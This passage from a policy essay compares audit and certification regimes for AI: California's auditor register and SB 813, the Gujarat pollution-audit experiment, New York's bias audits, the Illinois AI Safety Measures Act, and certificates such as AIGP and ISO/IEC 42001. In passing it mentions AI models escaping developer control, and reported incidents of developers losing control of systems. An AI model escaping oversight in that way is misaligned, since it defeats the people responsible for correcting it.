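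The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups called the bill premature, saying it would impose compulsory audits before proper standards or qualified auditors existed. The bill did not in fact require any company to commission an audit, but their complaint about standards was much stronger. According to Citizen Portal, which reports on public meetings, a Chamber representative told a committee that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust.

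This resembles Balfour's objection to a driving test. Newsom used Balfour's phrase, "a false sense of security", when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models, in 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). He worried that the public would feel safe while smaller models became just as dangerous. A register of untested auditors carries a similar risk, which the disclaimer on the agency's website only partly addresses.

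The opponents' complaint supports examining auditors as much as it supports having no register. In a letter against AB 1405, the Chamber and its allies argued that auditors should have "appropriate certification confirming their credentials". They preferred to start with voluntary audits and self-assessments, and to leave compulsory ones until the field had matured. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, also saw the bill's basic rules as a starting point. That view is reasonable, because a register would show the state who the auditors are and what people complain about, which would help it design an examination. But someone would have to return to the subject, and Britain took more than thirty years to add a test to its driving licence.

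### A credential for demonstrated expertise

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 813, which gives more weight to competence. Under it, the Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria and application requirements by 1 January 2028, a year before unregistered auditors have to stop work.

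The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit evidence of their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to check their claims. When it writes its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. These companies may pay it market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. A designated organisation must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of misconduct, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

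An applicant can therefore fail, which is not possible under the register. How often incompetent applicants fail will depend on how the agency examines them. It could test their competence by giving each one an AI system with known faults and seeing how many they find, or it could just read their paperwork. The law allows either, and reading the paperwork would be cheaper. But an applicant without the skill could then pass by having complete paperwork, as in Delhi.

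The agency must take advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know a lot about how AI systems fail, but their employers may prefer lenient auditors. Leland warned that a profession will set its own standard too high, but this may not apply when the companies it inspects help write the standard.

SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit or to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The bill's final Senate vote was 37 to 0, whereas ten senators had opposed the compulsory register. Auditors in California must therefore register, which involves no test, but can choose whether to seek the more demanding designation. A company that wants a covered audit can hire any registered auditor, including one that has never applied for designation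 or has been unable to get it.

An earlier draft of SB 813, from June 2026, linked the two schemes more closely. It would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for audits, decide when auditors should lose their registration and set the criteria for designation. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care and cybersecurity. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave the agency a smaller role. This answered the Chamber's objection but removed the duty to write minimum standards, which the agency could have used to judge ordinary registered auditors.

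### What an audit is worth in court

Developers may still want an audit to help them if someone sues. Under the enacted SB 813, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit of the system under a standard identified through the law. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself make a company liable.

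The 2025 version offered developers much more. It would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so the claimant could still have tried to prove otherwise. Claimants usually have to prove carelessness anyway, but the certificate would have counted in the developer's favour from the start.

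A reward of that size would have given many developers a reason to seek certification. It would also have made lenient certifiers attractive, because developers with dangerous models had the most to gain from legal protection. Edelman found similar adverse selection among buyers of website seals. The draft had safeguards, including conflict-of-interest rules and a duty to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met the certifier's requirements, but their effectiveness would have depended on how well the Attorney General supervised the certifiers.

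Under the enacted law, a court can consider who conducted an audit and how thorough it was, so a developer gains less from a lenient one. But developers also have less reason to commission an audit. An audit that found serious problems could help someone suing the developer, and a developer who suspects such problems can avoid creating that evidence by not commissioning one.

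## Auditors hired by the firms they audit: Gujarat, New York City and Illinois

A competence test can show that an auditor knows how to find a fault, but it shows much less about whether the auditor will report the fault to a client who doesn't want to hear about it. California's SB 813 lets AI companies pay market rates to the organisations that assess them, and in many other audit schemes the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Some of the best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in western India, where auditors had to be qualified but still produced reports that were of very little use.

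### Qualified auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants with a high potential to pollute. The state's pollution regulator had to approve each audit firm, which needed a suitable laboratory and staff trained in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. Each plant then picked an approved firm and paid it.

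Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly divided the plants into two groups of about the same size. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus if their figures were close to the technicians'.

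Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures tended to fall just below the limit. Honest error is unlikely to explain this, because faulty instruments would have produced some readings that were far too low and others that were too high.

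These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative a favourable audit was. If auditors never reported a clean plant as polluting, then of every 100 plants, the 41 that met the limit got a favourable report, and so did 52 of the 59 that broke it. A clean plant was only 1.13 times as likely as a polluting one to get a favourable report. A plant picked at random had a 41% chance of being clean, and a favourable audit raised that chance to 44%. The audit was therefore only slightly more informative than the British driving licence of 1903, which required no test.

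Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If the same reduction applied to the 52 polluting plants in this example, about ten would still get favourable reports, and 80% of all the plants with favourable reports would be clean.

Some audit firms worked in both groups. These firms reported more truthfully at plants the researchers had sent them to than at plants that had hired them. Their laboratories and their staff's degrees were the same in both cases, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

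Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants differ from one another). This was a modest change for a typical plant, but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme offenders, so their managers had the most to fear from an accurate report. In 2015 the regulator changed its audit rules to assign auditors at random.

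The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. It also concerned readings that a technician can check by putting another probe in a chimney. An auditor's opinion that an AI company has managed its risks well is harder to check.

### What honesty costs an auditor

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the parts of the reform might work better together. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $100,000 in future profit from a client, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $50,000 on average. If the regulator detects only 2% of false reports, an auditor who cares only about money will lie unless being caught would cost more than $2.5 million. If technicians recheck a fifth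 of all reports and recognise every false one they see, that threshold drops to $250,000.

If auditors are assigned at random, a plant cannot dismiss one for being honest. Honesty therefore no longer costs the auditor the $50,000, and even a small penalty is enough to deter lying. The plant could still offer a bribe, which is a good reason to keep the repeat measurements.

Skill is not part of this calculation. It helps an auditor find the truth, but it also helps them invent a plausible figure. Auditors still need to be competent, since an incompetent one may not find the truth at all.

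Defenders of audits paid for by the client usually argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any single client. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) makes this case for AI auditors, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse must have frightened other accountants. However, Andersen had one of the most valuable reputations in its profession and approved the accounts anyway. The fear of losing a reputation also deters lenient auditing only if people eventually learn the truth, as they did when Enron went bankrupt. The auditors in Gujarat had reputations too, but their customers were the plants, which may have preferred a firm known for leniency.

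In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took the choice of a listed company's auditor away from the managers whose figures are audited and gave it to a committee of independent directors. The company still pays for the audit. The Act also created a public board to inspect audit firms.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applied the client-paid model to software audits. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

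The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although the employer might well be breaking the laws against discrimination.

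The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues" within the scope of the audit. They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for, or has a financial interest in, the employer or the software's vendor. They do not mention training, experience, an examination or a register, so an impartial person without the skills to do an audit would meet the definition.

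A formal qualification could do more than add expense, even though the arithmetic is easy, because an auditor also has to decide which data to use. An employer without enough records of its own may be able to use other employers' records or artificial test data, and different data can give very different ratios. An auditor who understood statistics would be more likely to notice when the data did not resemble the employer's real applicants, but an employer that can choose its auditor can look for one who won't raise the matter.

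For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed experts and people who worked under the law. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors told them that it was hard to get data from employers and vendors. The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but the disagreement about auditors is to be expected when the definition of an auditor leaves out expertise.

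Few audits were made public. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report were not necessarily breaking the law. Some used no such software, and the city's narrow definition of a covered tool let others decide that theirs did not count. Because an outsider could not tell these employers from those ignoring the law, the paper calls the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

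### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and had received two in the two years to June 2025. When DiNapoli's staff tested the city's helpline by calling to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

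Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, because a rejected candidate rarely knows how software scored the others. California's register of AI auditors, which also relies on complaints, will have the same weakness.

The department had also looked at 32 companies on its own initiative and found one violation. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of the 17 might prove lawful after a full investigation, but the gap is too large for that to be the most likely explanation. The department probably lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a violation, or did not look very hard.

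The comptroller's audit is a small example of what independence can achieve. New York State's voters elect the comptroller, and the department could not choose him or stop paying him after an embarrassing report.

His findings concern the enforcement of the law, not the quality of the bias audits. Nobody has checked New York's auditors the way the technicians checked Gujarat's, by repeating a random sample of audits from the original data, so it is impossible to know how many of the published ratios are right.

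### What Illinois requires of an auditor

Illinois law requires auditors of AI developers to be both competent and independent. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later modifications, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that develops such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

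From 1 January 2028 each large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For instance, the model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must also commission an audit every year from the same date, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

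The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Illinois requires more than New York City does of a bias auditor, or than California does of a firm that merely registers. But the Act sets up no examination or list of approved auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is competent. A consultancy that had hired a few safety researchers on short contracts might qualify.

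Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make any payment conditional on its results. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, and the auditor knows this even if the contract doesn't mention it.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, reform | New York City | Illinois |
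|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Researchers, at random | Employer or vendor | Developer |
| Who pays | Plant | Common pool | Employer or vendor | Developer |
| Expertise required | Laboratory and trained staff | Laboratory and trained staff | None | "Demonstrated competence" |
| Routine repeat checks of audits | None | Yes, on a sample | None | None |

In the two respects that the Gujarat reform changed most directly, choice and payment, Illinois has adopted the old Gujarat rules.

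### What the auditor checks and who can read the report

The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents the developer has published with parts blacked out. The developer may set security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or forbidding copies and notes. Such rules are reasonable for a company with valuable secrets, but they could make the audit hard to check later, because the auditor may leave with few records of the evidence.

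Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who carried it out. The lead auditor must sign the report, which at least makes a named person answerable for it.

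Lawyers disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. Latham & Watkins describes an audit of compliance with the Act's requirements in general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit limited to the section on risk frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether a developer had reported a dangerous incident within the Act's 72-hour limit.

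On either reading, the developer writes its own main standard. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, and does not evaluate the model's capabilities or decide whether its safeguards are adequate. The Center complains that several companies' frameworks contain promises too vague to audit. One example it gives is a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which the company can keep to without consulting anyone.

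This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to run a particular test before every release risks an unfavourable audit if it misses one, but promising to "consider appropriate testing" carries very little risk. The Act requires each framework to cover certain subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the security of unreleased models, but a skilled and honest auditor could still report that a developer had complied with a poor framework.

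Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send a redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, but only to protect such things as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and it must give reasons as far as those concerns allow. California's AB 1405, by contrast, does not require auditors to publish anything.

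DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to read the full report. The developer must keep a full copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials deciding whether to sue will start with a version the developer has edited.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to commission the audit counts as a violation. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that must be audited. The penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who wrote a careless report would apparently have more to fear from bad publicity than from the Act.

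The Act also creates something very like the 1903 driving licence. From January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and there is no test of whether the company can build a safe model. For the first year, the statement, the fee and the duties to report on new models and serious incidents will be almost the only conditions Illinois sets for operating there.

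### A profession that does not yet exist

Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, objected that Illinois, in ordering an audit, had described "a profession that does not exist". NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and another technology trade group had opposed the bill for similar reasons, arguing that there were no certified auditors, no established methods and no authoritative safety standards to audit against.

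Much of this is correct. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises developers on compliance, also expects the shortage of auditors to matter. It warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or be too close to the companies. It suggests that developers start looking for auditors now, perhaps among firms that already audit cybersecurity.

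The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the trade groups' argument weak. It said that nearly 18 months would pass before the first audits, and that the Act would encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods. It also argued that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task that does not require settling disputes over how to measure a model's safety.

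The reply about demand is partly persuasive. Few people will train for a job that nobody pays for, and Britain appointed its driving examiners only after Parliament had decided to have a test. But those examiners worked for the government, which could train them to a common standard and dismiss the bad ones. In Illinois the demand will come from developers. If they want lenient audits, the Act will encourage auditors to provide them, as the audit market in Gujarat apparently did.

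The task is modest, which answers the complaint about standards better than the one about expertise. An auditor can fairly easily check that a company held a promised meeting, but checking that it ran a promised test properly requires knowing how such tests go wrong. For example, a model may perform badly because the testers gave it poor instructions, not because it lacks a dangerous ability.

A small profession also makes conflicts of interest worse. Only a handful of companies are likely to cross both of the Act's thresholds. An audit firm with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, whereas a firm with 200 loses half a per cent and so has less reason to be lenient. The field is also small enough that some specialists will have worked for the developers they audit, and others will hope to.

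An earlier version of New York State's RAISE Act, another law for large AI developers, contained a similar audit duty. According to the Center, negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks in which the industry had a strong influence. The Center favours compulsory audits and regrets the removal, but the final act does indeed contain no audit duty. Illinois faced much of the same opposition but had the support of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers most likely to need an audit. Their support must have made it harder to argue that audits were impractical.

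### Grading the audit as well as the auditor

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Two equally competent firms can both report finding no serious problems, although one spent a fortnight reading documents and the other had six months' access to the company's models and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the difference. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period, at level 1, to continuous checking that is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, at level 4. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced.

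Such a scale would make it harder for a company to pass off a cursory audit as a thorough one. It would be especially useful in Illinois, where two developers could satisfy the same legal duty with audits of very different depth. A yearly visit under a ban on taking notes would presumably rank low. But the level would indicate only how much a conscientious auditor could have discovered, not whether the auditor was conscientious. The auditor would also normally report the level, and one who is willing to soften the findings may be willing to overstate the level too.

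Even honest auditors with deep access may measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It adds that tests that reliably measure what the assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to construct, and that people can use an AI system in ways nobody predicted. On this view, sound assessment depends on better science and careful regulation as well as better auditors. The Gujarat technicians had an advantage because everyone agreed on what a particulate was and how much of it the law allowed.

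The difficulty also makes independence more important. If there are several defensible ways to run a test, an auditor who wants to please the client can pick the most flattering one without writing anything false. A technician who repeated the same test would get the same result and find nothing wrong. A recheck would therefore have to cover the choice of test, perhaps by asking a second team to design its own.

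### Evaluators whom the company does not choose

Some evaluators of AI models already feel the pressure that distorted audits in Gujarat. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reprinted her remark from the news site CalMatters and reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

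Her remark is second-hand and does not show that any evaluator has hidden a finding, but it does point to a source of pressure besides the fee. The Gujarat plants controlled the auditor's fee, while an AI company also controls access to its unreleased models, which an evaluator may need for research or to build a reputation in the field. Paying evaluators from a common pool would not remove that pressure if the company could still deny them access.

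On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would deal with the problem more directly by having the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines these as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before releasing them. Bauer-Kahan argues that much of what the public knows about recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

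The bill would reach further than the Illinois Act in other ways. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that the state's emergency services office could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. An evaluator's warning could therefore lead to action within days, whereas an Illinois audit may reach the public months after the events it describes.

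State assignment of evaluators is the part of the bill closest to the Gujarat reform, because a developer that cannot choose its evaluator cannot replace a strict one with a lenient one. To follow Gujarat fully, California would also need to prevent developers from controlling evaluators' pay and have other people recheck a sample of the evaluators' work.

Evaluators who spend every day inside a company may still come to see things its way. They eat with its staff, depend on its engineers for explanations and may want to work there later. The American nuclear regulator, which stations its own inspectors at power plants, limits how long each one can stay at the same plant. California could rotate its evaluators too, but it would have to keep replacing people who had just learned how a company's systems worked.

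Assigning auditors does not make them competent, either. Gujarat could send auditors to plants at random because the regulator had already approved enough of them, and any approved firm could measure smoke. If only two or three organisations understand how to evaluate the most advanced models, California will have little choice about whom to send, and developers will be able to guess which auditor they will get. The state would need a way to recognise expertise, such as the designation scheme in SB 813, before it could rely on assignment.

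A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would instead have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. This would answer the complaint that nobody certifies AI auditors, but developers would still hire the auditors themselves. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and Newsweek noted that it could conflict with some of California's proposals. If it displaced AB 1, AI developers would choose and pay their own government-approved auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

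## Examinations and certificates for AI professionals and companies

Illinois requires the auditors of large AI developers to have "demonstrated competence" but provides no examination to test it. Private organisations offer examinations, and an auditor who passes one can list the certificate on California's register. Companies can also buy certificates for the way they manage AI. Because applicants can fail, these credentials are more informative than a licence granted for a fee alone. However, an applicant can pass without showing that an AI system is safe or that they could recognise an unsafe one.

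### Three certificates for individuals

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate called the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). Anyone may sit the examination. According to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), candidates have three hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. The syllabus covers the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how a company should govern the development and use of AI. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study.

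One of the guide's sample questions asks for the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment. The options are to understand the return on investment, the potential benefits and harms, the computing power required or the design components. Somebody who had never seen an impact assessment could work out the answer from the name. Another sample question is harder to guess. Candidates must pick which three of five measurements a company should track once a model is in use, so a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

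ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information technology, sells a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates must already hold its general certificate for information systems auditors, or work in IT audit or advice and hold a listed accountancy or internal audit qualification. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, governance and risk make up 33% of the examination, the operation of AI systems 46%, and auditing tools and techniques only 21%. That small share is reasonable if the earlier qualification has already tested whether the candidate can audit.

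The fees below come from Open Exam Prep's *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential* and Training Camp's *What is AAIA*. Both companies help people prepare for the examinations.

| | AIGP | AAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone | Holders of a listed audit or accountancy qualification |
| Examination | 100 questions, 3 hours | 90 questions, 2½ hours |
| Examination fee | $649 for members, $799 for others | $459 for members, $599 for others |
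| Further fees | $250 every two years for non-members | $50 to apply, then a maintenance fee |
| Renewal | Every two years, by continuing education | Every three years, by continuing education |
| Audit of a real AI system | None | None |

According to IAPP's guide, AIGP holders need 20 continuing education credits a year, but Training Camp's *AIGP Certification*, which cites IAPP's handbooks as of November 2026, gives the requirement as 20 credits every two years. AAIA holders need 10 hours of AI training a year and must keep their original qualification active, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

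Neither organisation makes holders sit the examination again. Holders keep the certificate by paying and attending courses, and their knowledge may never be tested again. This is a weakness in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. ISACA does require holders to follow a code of ethics, and it can revoke the certificate of anyone who cheated in the examination.

PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, offers a more specialised certificate for lead auditors of AI management systems, the policies and processes through which a company runs its AI work. According to PECB (2026), the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited this certificate and a companion one for people who set up such systems on 18 August 2026. UKAS used ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. TRECCERT, which has American accreditation for similar certificates,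 explains that the standard requires certifiers to base their assessments on an analysis of the job and to develop secure and reliable examinations.

Accreditation is a good reason to believe that PECB runs its examination properly, but it doesn't make the examination broader. PECB's announcement refers to people "implementing and auditing AI systems", although the certificate concerns management systems. A holder could be excellent at checking whether a company follows its own procedures without knowing how to test a model.

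PECB's usual rules for the full lead auditor title also require five years of work experience and 300 hours of auditing, so PECB comes closest of the three to requiring practical work. But the hours don't show whether the audits were right, since an auditor in Gujarat could have built up 300 hours by inventing figures.

### Do people who pass do better audits?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing audits by people who hold these certificates with audits by people who don't. IAPP and ISACA do not appear to publish pass rates either, though a pass rate alone would not show whether certificate holders do better audits. The useful test in the earlier invented example passed 660 of 1,000 applicants. An examiner who passed 66% of applicants by lot would have the same pass rate, but the certificate would carry no information about the holder's ability.

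A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether auditors with a certificate find more faults in AI systems than auditors without one. Researchers could plant a dozen faults in an AI system, give the same system to both groups and count how many faults each auditor found. They would need to allow for experience, particularly with the AAIA, because its holders were already qualified auditors when they took the examination.

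For now there is only indirect evidence. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI, studied the skills that AI auditors need. They found that audit firms trained their own staff, partly because few available courses were of practical use. They thought that existing certificates such as IAPP's might supply some of these skills. If employers believed that a certificate showed someone was ready to audit, they would have less need to train new auditors themselves.

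### What a company's certificate covers

The best-known certificate for companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. ISO/IEC (2025) defines such a system as a set of policies, objectives and processes, so the certificate does not cover any model.

Suppose a company makes software that looks for tumours in scans. It decides that the software may miss up to 5% of them, records its reasons, runs a test and finds that it misses 4%. An auditor can check that the company assessed the risk, that the right person approved the limit and that the test took place. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum for missed tumours, so a competitor with a limit of 1% could hold the same certificate. A company that wants to put a mark of conformity on the software itself needs a separate product certification scheme.

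Good management still has some value. If nobody at a company is responsible for investigating complaints, a fault can go on harming people for months after the first report. An auditor can check whether anyone has that responsibility without knowing anything about tumours. But a hospital choosing between two products needs to know how often each one is wrong.

Accreditation bodies recognise the problem. IAF (2025), reporting on a Canadian pilot, described the standard as intentionally general. Where the risks are higher, it recommended pairing the standard with industry-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules. Certifiers already use such schemes for food safety and for tracing timber from the forest. A scheme for medical software could set a maximum error rate and the number of scans the auditor must check.

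### From application to surveillance audit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has been through more of the certification process than most AI developers. An applicant and its certifier first agree which activities the certificate will cover. AWS's certificate covers four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other companies; Q Business, a workplace assistant; a tool that extracts text from documents; and a tool that transcribes speech. A certificate is not evidence about work it doesn't cover, so a customer has to read it before relying on it.

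The certifier then audits the applicant in two stages, according to DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001*. In the first, auditors generally read the applicant's documents and decide whether it is ready. In the second, they look for evidence that staff follow those documents. AWS announced that it had passed in November 2024. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each year between, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that AWS passed its first in November 2025 with no findings. On this timetable, AWS will need a new certificate in late 2027.

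"No findings" means that the auditors recorded no departures from the standard in the material they examined. It doesn't mean that they tested the services and found no faults, because testing the services was not their job. AWS did not say in its announcement how long the audit took or which records the auditors sampled, so a customer cannot judge from it how thorough they were.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received its certificate in January 2025. Anthropic (2025) called this independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, which is a fair description of what the standard covers. The company also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's main elements. The certifier's job was to check that Anthropic had a process for verifying how Claude behaves, but a hasty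 reader could conclude that the certifier had verified the behaviour itself.

### Who checks the certifiers?

Companies choose and pay their certifiers, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules meant to keep certifiers of AI management systems competent and impartial despite this. Certifiers must show that their staff have the necessary technical knowledge and experience. Under the final draft of the standard, they may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out clients' internal audits under any name. They must also have insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' turnover.

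The rules on how long an audit must take may be just as important. If certifiers could set the time themselves, one that spent two days on an audit could undercut a careful competitor that spent ten, and clients who only wanted the certificate would choose the cheaper one. Under the final draft, the time depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. This is an awkward measure because a small team can run a powerful model, but certifiers can also adjust the time for other factors.

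None of these rules prevents a company from leaving a strict certifier for a more lenient one. The standard also applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001 and "is not a standard for any and all AI audit", as Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, pointed out in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025). A firm that tests models for dangerous abilities, for example, does not have to follow it.

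Accreditation bodies check certifiers partly by reading their documents. NABCB, India's accreditation body, has a form for this, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column of a checklist, then the assessors complete the rest. Accreditation bodies also watch certifiers at work. UKAS reported in 2025 that it was conducting witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, with seven certifiers close to finishing and another 12 having applied. That November, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first to get UKAS accreditation for this work.

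Watching an audit is much better than reading about one, because an assessor can notice when an auditor accepts a weak answer. But auditors will take more care when they know an assessor is in the room. Accreditation bodies could avoid this problem by later sending a second team to a sample of certified companies and comparing the results, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them, just as companies pay certifiers. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* refers certifiers to the American body's fee schedule. Certifiers have fewer accreditation bodies to choose from than companies have certifiers, so it is harder, though not impossible, for them to shop around for a lenient one. Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ANAB accreditation, was also one of the seven certifiers close to UKAS accreditation.

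ANAB now requires certifiers to meet ISO/IEC 42006 as well as the older general rules. Schellman certified Anthropic six months before that standard was published, so ANAB could not have held Schellman to the published version. Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may therefore look the same even though the certifiers worked under different rules.

### Britain's plan for a profession

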